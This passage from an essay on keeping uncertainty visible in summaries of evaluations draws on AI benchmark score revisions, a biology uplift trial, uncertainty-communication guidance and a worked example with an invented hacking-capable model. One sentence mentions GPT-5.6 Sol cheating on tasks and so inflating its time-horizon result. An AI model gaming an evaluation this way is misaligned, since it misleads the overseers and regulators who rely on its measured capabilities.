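| TNW, launch coverage | 99.9% | Nowhere |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI sent journalists a draft with Franzen's 98.6 percent score and then published a higher one, so Franzen's figure was not a mistake. The change may be innocent. OpenAI's policy is to publish the best score at any reasoning effort, and in ARC Prize's results for the adapter, Astra scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent two settings lower.

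Forlini also found that other numbers changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2 to 2 percent on launch day and was back at 4.2 the next day, so a journalist who copied the post correctly on launch evening would have had an outdated figure by the following night. OpenAI told her that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, suggested that developers who revise a score should explain what changed. Without an explanation, a reader who finds two scores for the same test can't tell which is the correction.

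ARC Prize also left a condition out of its summary. The summary states that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, but only the body explains that this was with the adapter. OpenAI's launch post quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt making the same claim, again without mentioning the adapter. So a careful reader who remembers 62.7 percent as the fair score might still wrongly assume that the 96 percent was measured under the same conditions.

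A caveat can also become stronger between the original posts and the news coverage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gave both scores and reported warnings that Astra's records relied on "heavy prompt optimization". Neither ARC Prize's post nor OpenAI's describes this for ARC-AGI-3. Both attribute the higher score to what the harness lets the model remember.

### One laboratory trial with two accurate summaries

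In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where nobody taught them the techniques.

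The researchers had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate on its own. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five people without it (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

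With so few successes, one more person finishing with AI and one fewer without it would have reversed the result, making the rates 6.5 and 5.3 percent. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40 and 19 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore ran an analysis they had not planned before the trial, pooling the results of all five tasks, including the two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Their statistical model gave an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at all. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's plain-language summary, gives the rates for the individual tasks behind this estimate.

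| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Someone could accurately summarize the trial in either of these ways:

> Novices with AI completed the core tasks slightly less often than novices without it.

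> Novices with AI were probably better at a typical laboratory task, with an estimated success rate about 1.4 times as high.

An official who read only the first summary would probably worry less about AI and biological weapons than one who read only the second. The summaries don't contradict each other, because one counts the few people who finished everything and the other uses all the tasks. Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. A better short version would be: "AI models from mid-2025 probably didn't help novices enormously, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit."

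Hong and colleagues include both results in their abstract but give an interval only for the second. Active Site's summary then mixes the two analyses. Right after the observed rates of 5 and 7 percent, it gives a best estimate that AI's effect lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times, an interval that comes from the unplanned analysis of the core tasks. The interval for the observed rates starts at 0.24, so a reader would think the main comparison was more precise than it was.

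The press also chose different results. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that four people had finished with AI and five without it, and that the models provided "no significant uplift". Statisticians use "significant" for a difference that would be surprising if there were no real effect, but many readers will take the phrase to mean that AI gave no important help, which the trial didn't establish. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* reported the lack of overall improvement in its text but used the most favorable task for its headline. Without the 55 percent achieved by the group without AI, a reader could credit AI with all of that success.

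The date is another caveat that matters to the decision. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), noted that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title, so anyone who cites the paper also cites its main limitation. The Hindustan Times article instead calls it "a study published in February", which makes the models sound newer than they were.

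*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. But greater accuracy helps only if novices ask the right questions and can carry out the advice. In the original trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

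There is some evidence that the trial changed experts' minds. The author writing for METR reports that it led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk converged after the forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions. The other forecasts may have contributed as much to the convergence as the trial did.

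### What three chosen cases can show

These cases show that an evaluator can drop a condition from its own summary and that a developer can leave a fair comparison out of an announcement. They can't show how often this happens, because they are not a random sample. All three concern prominent results with an obvious controversy, which gave journalists a reason to report the qualifications. Journalists may be less careful with a dull caveat, such as the number of times a tester ran a model. A search for coverage of a disputed score is also more likely to find articles that discuss the dispute than short items that only repeat the score.

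To measure how often caveats disappear, researchers would have to draw test results at random, list the important caveats for each before reading the coverage, and then check every article that mentions the result. That includes articles that mention it only in passing, where a number is most likely to appear without caveats. This would show whether the caveats were present, but not whether readers understood or acted on them.

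## Designing layers that keep the uncertainty

In 1999, De Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, publicly criticized the institute's use of models. The press and politicians began to question whether its environmental data were reliable. The institute then worked with Utrecht University and the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency on guidance for writers of policy reports.

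Wardekker, Kloprogge and colleagues warn in *Guide for Uncertainty Communication* (2013) that a summary with many pages about uncertainty may quickly "disappear into a drawer", but that hardly anyone will read about the uncertainty if all of it is in an appendix. The Institute of Medicine found in *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) that the US Environmental Protection Agency has often relied on appendixes, and that it ran many uncertainty analyses but did not always give the range of possible outcomes in its summaries.

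### Progressive disclosure

The Dutch researchers Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Wardekker recommend progressive disclosure in *Uncertainty Communication* (2007). The idea comes from computer system design, where users see simple information first and more specialized information if they want it. The researchers apply it to everything an agency publishes about a finding. The outermost layer might be one line on the eight o'clock news, and the innermost a footnote in the technical appendix of a background report.

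Kloprogge and colleagues start with evidence that people read little of a report. They cite one study in which members of parliament read about a quarter of a policy text, and another in which policymakers read 9 percent. They consider the lower figure more realistic because those policymakers were reading a report they needed for work, with limited time and the usual interruptions from phone calls. Readers in such studies spent most of their time on the summary, introduction, conclusions and recommendations.

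| | Outer layers | Inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of stating uncertainty | To put the results and advice in context | To account for the methods and results |
| Form | Part of the main message | Separate and explicit |
| Emphasis | What the uncertainty means for policy | Its type, size and sources |
| Language | Plain | Technical |
| Detail | Only what matters for policy | As much as possible |

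The second row has a weakness. Kloprogge and colleagues let writers express uncertainty in the outer layers with only a "may" or a "might", the kind of word the headline writer deleted from the Ruritanian missile report.

The researchers' main tool is a planning table with one row per layer. The writers fill it in with key words before they draft the text:

1. List every layer, including press releases, talks and web pages.
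2. For each layer, enter its readers and the space available, in sentences, paragraphs or pages.
3. Add the main message and what readers need to know about how the study was done.
4. Add the uncertainties that belong in that layer. The table has separate columns for gaps in the data, weak evidence, choices that depend on values, consequences for policy, and whether more research would help.
5. Check that the most widely read parts contain all the essential uncertainty, and that the layers agree.

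Analysts, supervisors and communication specialists all change a report, and some shorten it late. If they have all agreed on the table, they can check each cut against it. With such a table, the editor who dropped the condition about foreign components from the Ruritanian missile report would have found that condition listed under consequences for policy.

The final check also covers earlier reports on the same subject. It could have caught that Anthropic included a caveat about weapons for Mythos 5.1 but left it out for Opus 5.5.

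To decide what is essential, the writers look for situations in which an error would matter most. These include situations where the result is close to a legal limit, an error in one direction would be much more harmful than in the other, catastrophe is possible, or a choice made during the study conflicts with the values of people it affects.

The layer a caveat appears in also affects who finds it. People who like a report's conclusion may skip the doubts about it, while some who dislike it search for weaknesses. A caveat that appears only in an appendix is therefore most likely to reach the report's opponents. Kloprogge and colleagues describe footnotes that became "dynamite" when somebody discovered them, destroying the credibility of a whole risk study.

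### What Dutch policymakers wanted and read

For *Uncertainty communication in environmental assessments* (2008), Wardekker, van der Sluijs and colleagues asked readers of the Environmental Balance what they wanted from the report. It is a yearly report on the Dutch environment, written mainly for national policymakers. The researchers held a half-day workshop with seven policymakers and another with nine policy advisers, most of them consultants. They also surveyed 29 readers, 27 of whom answered the multiple-choice questions.

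The policymakers wanted only a little uncertainty information in the main text, all of it directly relevant to policy. The rest could go in appendices. When the researchers asked, none of the policymakers had read the appendix on uncertainty in the 2005 edition.

The advisers wanted as much uncertainty information as possible in the main text, because they thought policymakers treated the report's numbers as more certain than they were. They also pointed out that many policymakers read only the chapters on their own field. An important caveat should therefore appear in the relevant chapter's summary or conclusions as well as in the summary at the front.

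In the survey, 74 percent of respondents wanted more about what the uncertainty implied, while 41 percent wanted more about its sources and types. When the country had an even chance of meeting a target, policymakers cared less about the exact probability than about how far it might miss and what they could do about it. A statement such as "There is a 50 percent chance of missing the target, probably by a small amount" would therefore help them more than a more precise figure of 48 percent.

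Changes to old figures confused them too. Between 1996 and 2002, the agency repeatedly recalculated Dutch ammonia emissions for 1995, and its estimates changed by roughly as much as the error margin it published in 2002. In the survey, 72 percent wanted the report to pay specific attention to such changes. Without an explanation, a reader who compares two editions can't tell whether emissions changed or only the method, just as readers of OpenAI's launch post couldn't tell why Astra's scores had changed.

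The participants also objected that an "overdose" of uncertainty could paralyze decisions and weaken a proposal in negotiations. Some suspected researchers of using uncertainty to avoid giving a definite answer. Others complained that economists state less uncertainty than environmental scientists, which makes environmental policy look shakier by comparison.

These were small groups of people willing to spend an afternoon discussing uncertainty, so they probably liked the subject more than most officials do. One policymaker who declined to take part called uncertainties "annoying" and thought people picked whichever ones suited them. The answers are useful for planning a report, but the researchers did not compare reports written with and without the planning table, so we don't yet know whether it leaves readers better informed.

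### Food safety advice at three levels

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes more than 500 assessments and reports a year and writes news stories or other supporting material for about a tenth of them. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* divides audiences into entry, informed and technical levels, mainly by how much science they are likely to know. A single news story can serve more than one level, with a headline and opening that anyone can understand and details further down.

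EFSA also lists eight forms that a statement about uncertainty can take. The examples here concern an invented food additive.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Unqualified conclusion | "The additive is safe at this dose." |
| Source of uncertainty | "All the long-term studies used rats." |
| Direction or size, in words or symbols | "Relying on rats probably overstates the risk." |
| Inconclusive assessment | "We cannot conclude whether the additive is safe." |
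| Precise probability | "We are 90% certain that nobody will exceed the safe dose." |
| Approximate probability | "We are 66–90% certain that nobody will exceed the safe dose." |
| Probability distribution | A graph of how likely different values of the average intake are |
| Two-dimensional distribution | A graph of how intake varies between people, with a band showing the uncertainty |

With help from the scientists, EFSA's communicators first choose their main messages and identify the forms that apply to each. They then follow separate instructions for each form and level. If experts see a 5 percent chance that a virus will arrive, the entry-level text says they are 95 percent certain it won't. The informed level repeats this figure, then gives the main reasons why the virus might or might not arrive.

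Writing "95 percent certain it won't" instead of "5 percent certain" prevents readers from mistaking the forecast for a weak yes. But for a very harmful virus, it may sound too reassuring, which is what Sherman Kent feared about "probably not". An official deciding whether to buy vaccine needs to know about the 5 percent chance of an outbreak and how bad it could be.

EFSA forbids communicators from replacing the scientists' numbers with words. The 2013 Dutch guide instead recommends words mainly for the outer layers and numbers for the inner ones, because many people find words easier to understand and remember. In experiments, readers understood probability words better when ranges appeared beside them, which supports EFSA's approach, but the experiments did not test what people remember a week later.

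EFSA wants headlines to express the same certainty as the assessment, which is less drastic than the WMD Commission's proposal to remove claims from headlines. It also wants writers to make clear that the conclusion already takes the listed uncertainties into account. Otherwise a reader may see "no safety concern", read the uncertainties, and discount the conclusion for them again.

Officials often want a clear answer, and sometimes the law requires one. In those cases the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must report "safe", "not safe" or "cannot conclude", and its communicators must leave the uncertainty out of the main message, though they may mention it lower down. This can be reasonable if officials decided in advance how much doubt they would accept, because "safe" then means that the remaining doubt is below that level. But readers can't tell whether an additive passed easily or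 only just, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for another study.

EFSA acknowledges that the evidence behind its guidance is limited and that it based some instructions on judgment. It calls for more research with actual decision makers on whether different formats lead to different decisions.

### Uncertainty and trust

Many scientists fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. This fear has some basis, since people tend to dislike unknown odds. Most would rather have a 30 percent chance of winning something than a chance somewhere between 20 and 40 percent.

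EFSA cites studies in which people said they preferred scientists to be open about uncertainty. In one, participants wanted to hear about it as soon as anyone identified it. They accepted uncertainty that came from the scientific process more readily than uncertainty that came from a government's failure to act. EFSA infers that a report is less likely to cause alarm if it mentions what the authorities are doing about the uncertainty.

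The effect of uncertainty on fear seems to depend on the subject. In another study EFSA cites, uncertainty raised perceived risk more for technologies, such as pesticides and genetically modified organisms, than for natural hazards such as Salmonella. Wardekker and colleagues (2008) mention research in which stating uncertainty did not change perceived risk on average, though some formats made it easier for people to dismiss a risk or to justify worrying more.

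Most of this evidence concerns what people want and how dangerous something seems to them, not how much they trust the source. Someone can want to hear about every doubt and then trust the scientists less for having so many. Some loss of trust may be justified. If a reader learns from a caveat that an estimate comes from one small test and relies on it less, the caveat has worked. Loss of trust is more worrying when it spreads to well-supported findings from the same authors.

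Hiding a doubt can damage trust too, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found when it had to withdraw its endorsement of the summary of its Reactor Safety Study. We can't learn from such cases how often hidden doubts stay hidden, and authors who expect to get away with it may still be tempted. But hiding a doubt is not worth the risk in a report that thousands of people will read, including critics who search the footnotes.

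### One record, two views

Reuel and colleagues built a version of progressive disclosure into Evaluation Cards, their public collection of AI test results. The software keeps one record of each result. By default, it displays a summary for regulators and other non-technical readers, and researchers can switch to a more detailed mode.

| Information | Summary mode | Research mode |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test settings | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" | A list of the missing settings |
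| Scores that disagree | A warning in plain language | The size of the difference and the settings that differ |
| How scoring works | One sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher" | The type of score, its limits and details of any AI judge |

The summary mode also has short notes on each benchmark with three fixed fields: what the benchmark measures, its "Main caveat", and its intended use. The fixed caveat field forces someone to choose the most important caveat and put it where every reader will look. Because both modes draw on the same record, an editor can't update one and forget the other, as can happen with a system card and a launch post.

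The design has limits. One field is too small for a benchmark with two serious problems. The notes also describe the benchmark as a whole, while many caveats concern one result. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating affected its own time horizon, but not those of models that solved the same tasks without cheating. The separate warnings about settings and disagreements could catch some of these problems, but only if somebody has recorded the details. The tool that supplies benchmark descriptions had matching records for only 211 of the collection's 635 benchmarks.

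Interviewees liked the cards, and one policy specialist called the time saved "huge". When Reuel and colleagues published their paper in June 2026, systematic usability testing was still planned. The interviews suggest that policy readers find the cards convenient, but we can't tell from this whether they remember the main caveat or make better decisions because of it.

### Model M in four layers

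We can try these methods together on Model M, the invented AI model that can probably break into company networks. Suppose a regulator must decide whether the developer may sell it to anyone or only to vetted customers. The regulator limits sales to vetted customers when a model could break into more than 20% of typical small-company networks.

The original finding gave Model M a success rate of 30 to 55 percent. Before summarizing it, the writers trace this range back to the tests. Model M broke into 25 of 60 test networks, but descriptions of 20 of them were online before its training.

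| Test networks | Break-ins | Success rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described online | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43–82% |
| Not described online | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18–45% |
| All | 25 of 60 | 42% | 30–54% |

The interval for all 60 networks is entirely above the regulator's limit of 20 percent, but the interval for the 40 that could not have been described in Model M's training data includes the limit. Model M may have memorized information about the other 20, or they may have been easier. The caveat about training data is therefore decision-critical, because without it a regulator would think the case much clearer than it is.

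It is better to report the result for the 40 networks alone than to report the combined result with a warning, because a careless editor could delete the warning and leave the inflated number in the summary. This follows Wardekker and colleagues' advice to choose main messages that still hold given the uncertainties.

Next they fill in a short planning table.

| Layer | Main readers | Space | Contents |
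|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Ministers and journalists | One line | Likelihood, type of network, disagreement |
| Summary | The regulator | Half a page | Both probabilities and every decision-critical caveat |
| Body | The regulator's staff | 20 pages | Methods, all results, reasons for the disagreement |
| Annex | Other testers | No limit | Records of every attempt and a full statement of the dissent |

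For the headline, they write "Model M can probably break into some unwatched company networks, but testers disagree". The summary marks each decision-critical caveat with a letter and the place where readers can find the evidence:

> Two of the three institutes that tested Model M estimate a 75 percent chance that it could break into more than 20 in every 100 typical small-company networks. The third estimates a 25 percent chance, because the test networks ran older software than most companies use **(A: section 4, annex 1)**. Model M broke into 12 of 40 test networks. On this evidence alone, its success rate could be from 18 to 45 in 100. We left out 20 networks that it may have remembered from its training data **(B: section 3, annex 2)**. Nobody was watching the test networks for intruders, so we do not know how Model M would do on networks that staff monitor **(C: section 2, annex 3)**.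 If the regulator restricts sales when the danger is more likely than not, the majority view supports a restriction now, but if it needs to be 90 percent sure, no institute's view supports one. Tests on newer software would take two months and could settle the disagreement.

The body has room to explain caveat B:

> **Section 3.** Model M broke into 13 of the 20 networks described online and 12 of the other 40. The 20 may have been easier, but we cannot rule out that the model had memorized them. Including them would raise its success rate from 30% to 42%. Annex 2 lists both groups.

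The annex contains the evidence, one network at a time:

> **Annex 2, network 17.** A description of this network appeared online eight months before the training data ended. Model M got in after three hours. File 17 contains the full record of the attempt.

A checklist such as STREAM can help the authors fill in the annex, but they have to decide for themselves which caveats to move up into the summary. For each caveat, they can ask what the regulator might do if the summary left it out.

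| Caveat | Where it appears above the body | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| A. One institute disagrees | Headline and summary | Restricting sales at once, when two months of tests could settle the question |
| B. Model M may have remembered some networks | Summary | Believing that Model M is clearly over the limit |
| C. Nobody was watching the networks | Headline and summary | Overlooking a remedy, such as helping companies watch for intruders |

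The summary uses percentages to express how sure the institutes are, and counts such as "20 in every 100" to express how often Model M succeeds. EFSA recommends this separation because "a 75 percent chance of a 20 percent success rate" is easy to misread. Counts can also make calculations easier. The Institute of Medicine describes an experiment in which 24 doctors had to combine several figures about a cancer test. Only one got the right answer from percentages, compared with 16 from counts.

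The summary is under 200 words, which is still short enough for a busy official. Including every limitation, such as the time allowed per attempt or the rules for scoring a partial break-in, would have made it much longer. Those details can stay in the body because they wouldn't change the decision. Ranges also take little space. One Environmental Protection Agency table gives the number of nonfatal heart attacks that an air quality standard would prevent in 2020 as "5,000 (2,500–7,500)".

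The Dutch participants suspected that hedges protect researchers, which is fair when a hedge could cover any outcome. The 2013 guide uses the term "pseudo-inaccuracy" for a result too vague to prove wrong, such as "Model M may pose some risk in certain circumstances". The Model M summary exposes its authors to more criticism, because the new tests could show that either the majority or the third institute was wrong.

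An official who wants a clear answer can get one from the last paragraph, but must first say how sure the regulator has to be before it restricts sales. The testers shouldn't choose that level, because it depends on how the regulator weighs a possible wave of break-ins against keeping a useful product from most customers.

### Testing the summary on readers

The authors know what they meant, so they are badly placed to judge whether the summary is clear. Kloprogge and colleagues advise writers to test a text on members of its audience, and the 2013 guide recommends trying out figures on people who don't know the subject. A small test for Model M could work like this:

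1. Before the test, the authors write down the answers they hope to get, which are 75 percent and caveats A, B and C.
2. Ten officials who have not worked on the report read only the summary for three minutes and hand it back.
3. After ten minutes of other work, they say what chance the two institutes see that Model M could exceed the limit, and what might make the finding wrong or limit where it applies.
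4. The authors compare the two sets of answers.

The delay prevents readers from copying the number, as they could in the experiment with brackets beside probability words. The question also has to be about what the institutes think, because readers can understand the summary and still disagree with it.

Suppose eight readers mention caveat A, four mention B and seven mention C. The first measure is the share of caveats recalled:

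(8 + 4 + 7) / (10 readers × 3 caveats) = 19/30, or 63 percent.

The second measure is the mean gap between each reader's probability and the authors'. The readers answer 75, 75, 80, 90, 70, 50, 95, 75, 60 and 90 percent. Ignoring whether each answer is too high or too low, the mean gap is

(0 + 0 + 5 + 15 + 5 + 25 + 20 + 0 + 15 + 15) / 10 = 10 percentage points.

Only three of the ten readers gave the right number, but the average of all ten answers, 76 percent, is close to correct because the errors nearly cancel out. A single regulator reads the summary once, so the typical size of an error matters more than the average answer.

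The overall share of caveats recalled can also hide a problem. If all ten readers remembered A and C but none remembered B, the share would rise to 67 percent, even though B could change the decision. Report writers should therefore set a minimum for each caveat before the test, such as recall by seven out of ten readers.

Caveat B fails because only four of the ten readers recall it. It comes at the end of a paragraph, and the summary doesn't explain why it matters. The authors could rewrite it as "Model M did twice as well on 20 other networks, but we left them out because it may have remembered them." They would then need ten new readers, since the first ten have already seen the question. If eight of the new readers recall B and the results for the other two caveats stay the same, the share of caveats recalled rises to 23/30, or 77 percent. With so few readers, luck could explain much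 of that improvement, but a test this small can still reveal a sentence that most people miss.

This test can't show whether caveat B affects decisions. To find out, the authors could randomly assign each official in a larger group to read either this summary or one based on all 60 networks, then ask whether they would restrict sales. If both groups answered the same way, either the caveat mattered less than the authors thought or the officials were ignoring it. Asking the officials for their reasons would help show which.

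Volunteers in a test also know that someone will question them. Wardekker and colleagues made a similar point about their workshops, whose subject drew attention to uncertainty as ordinary reading would not. An official who reads the summary between two meetings will probably remember less than the test suggests.
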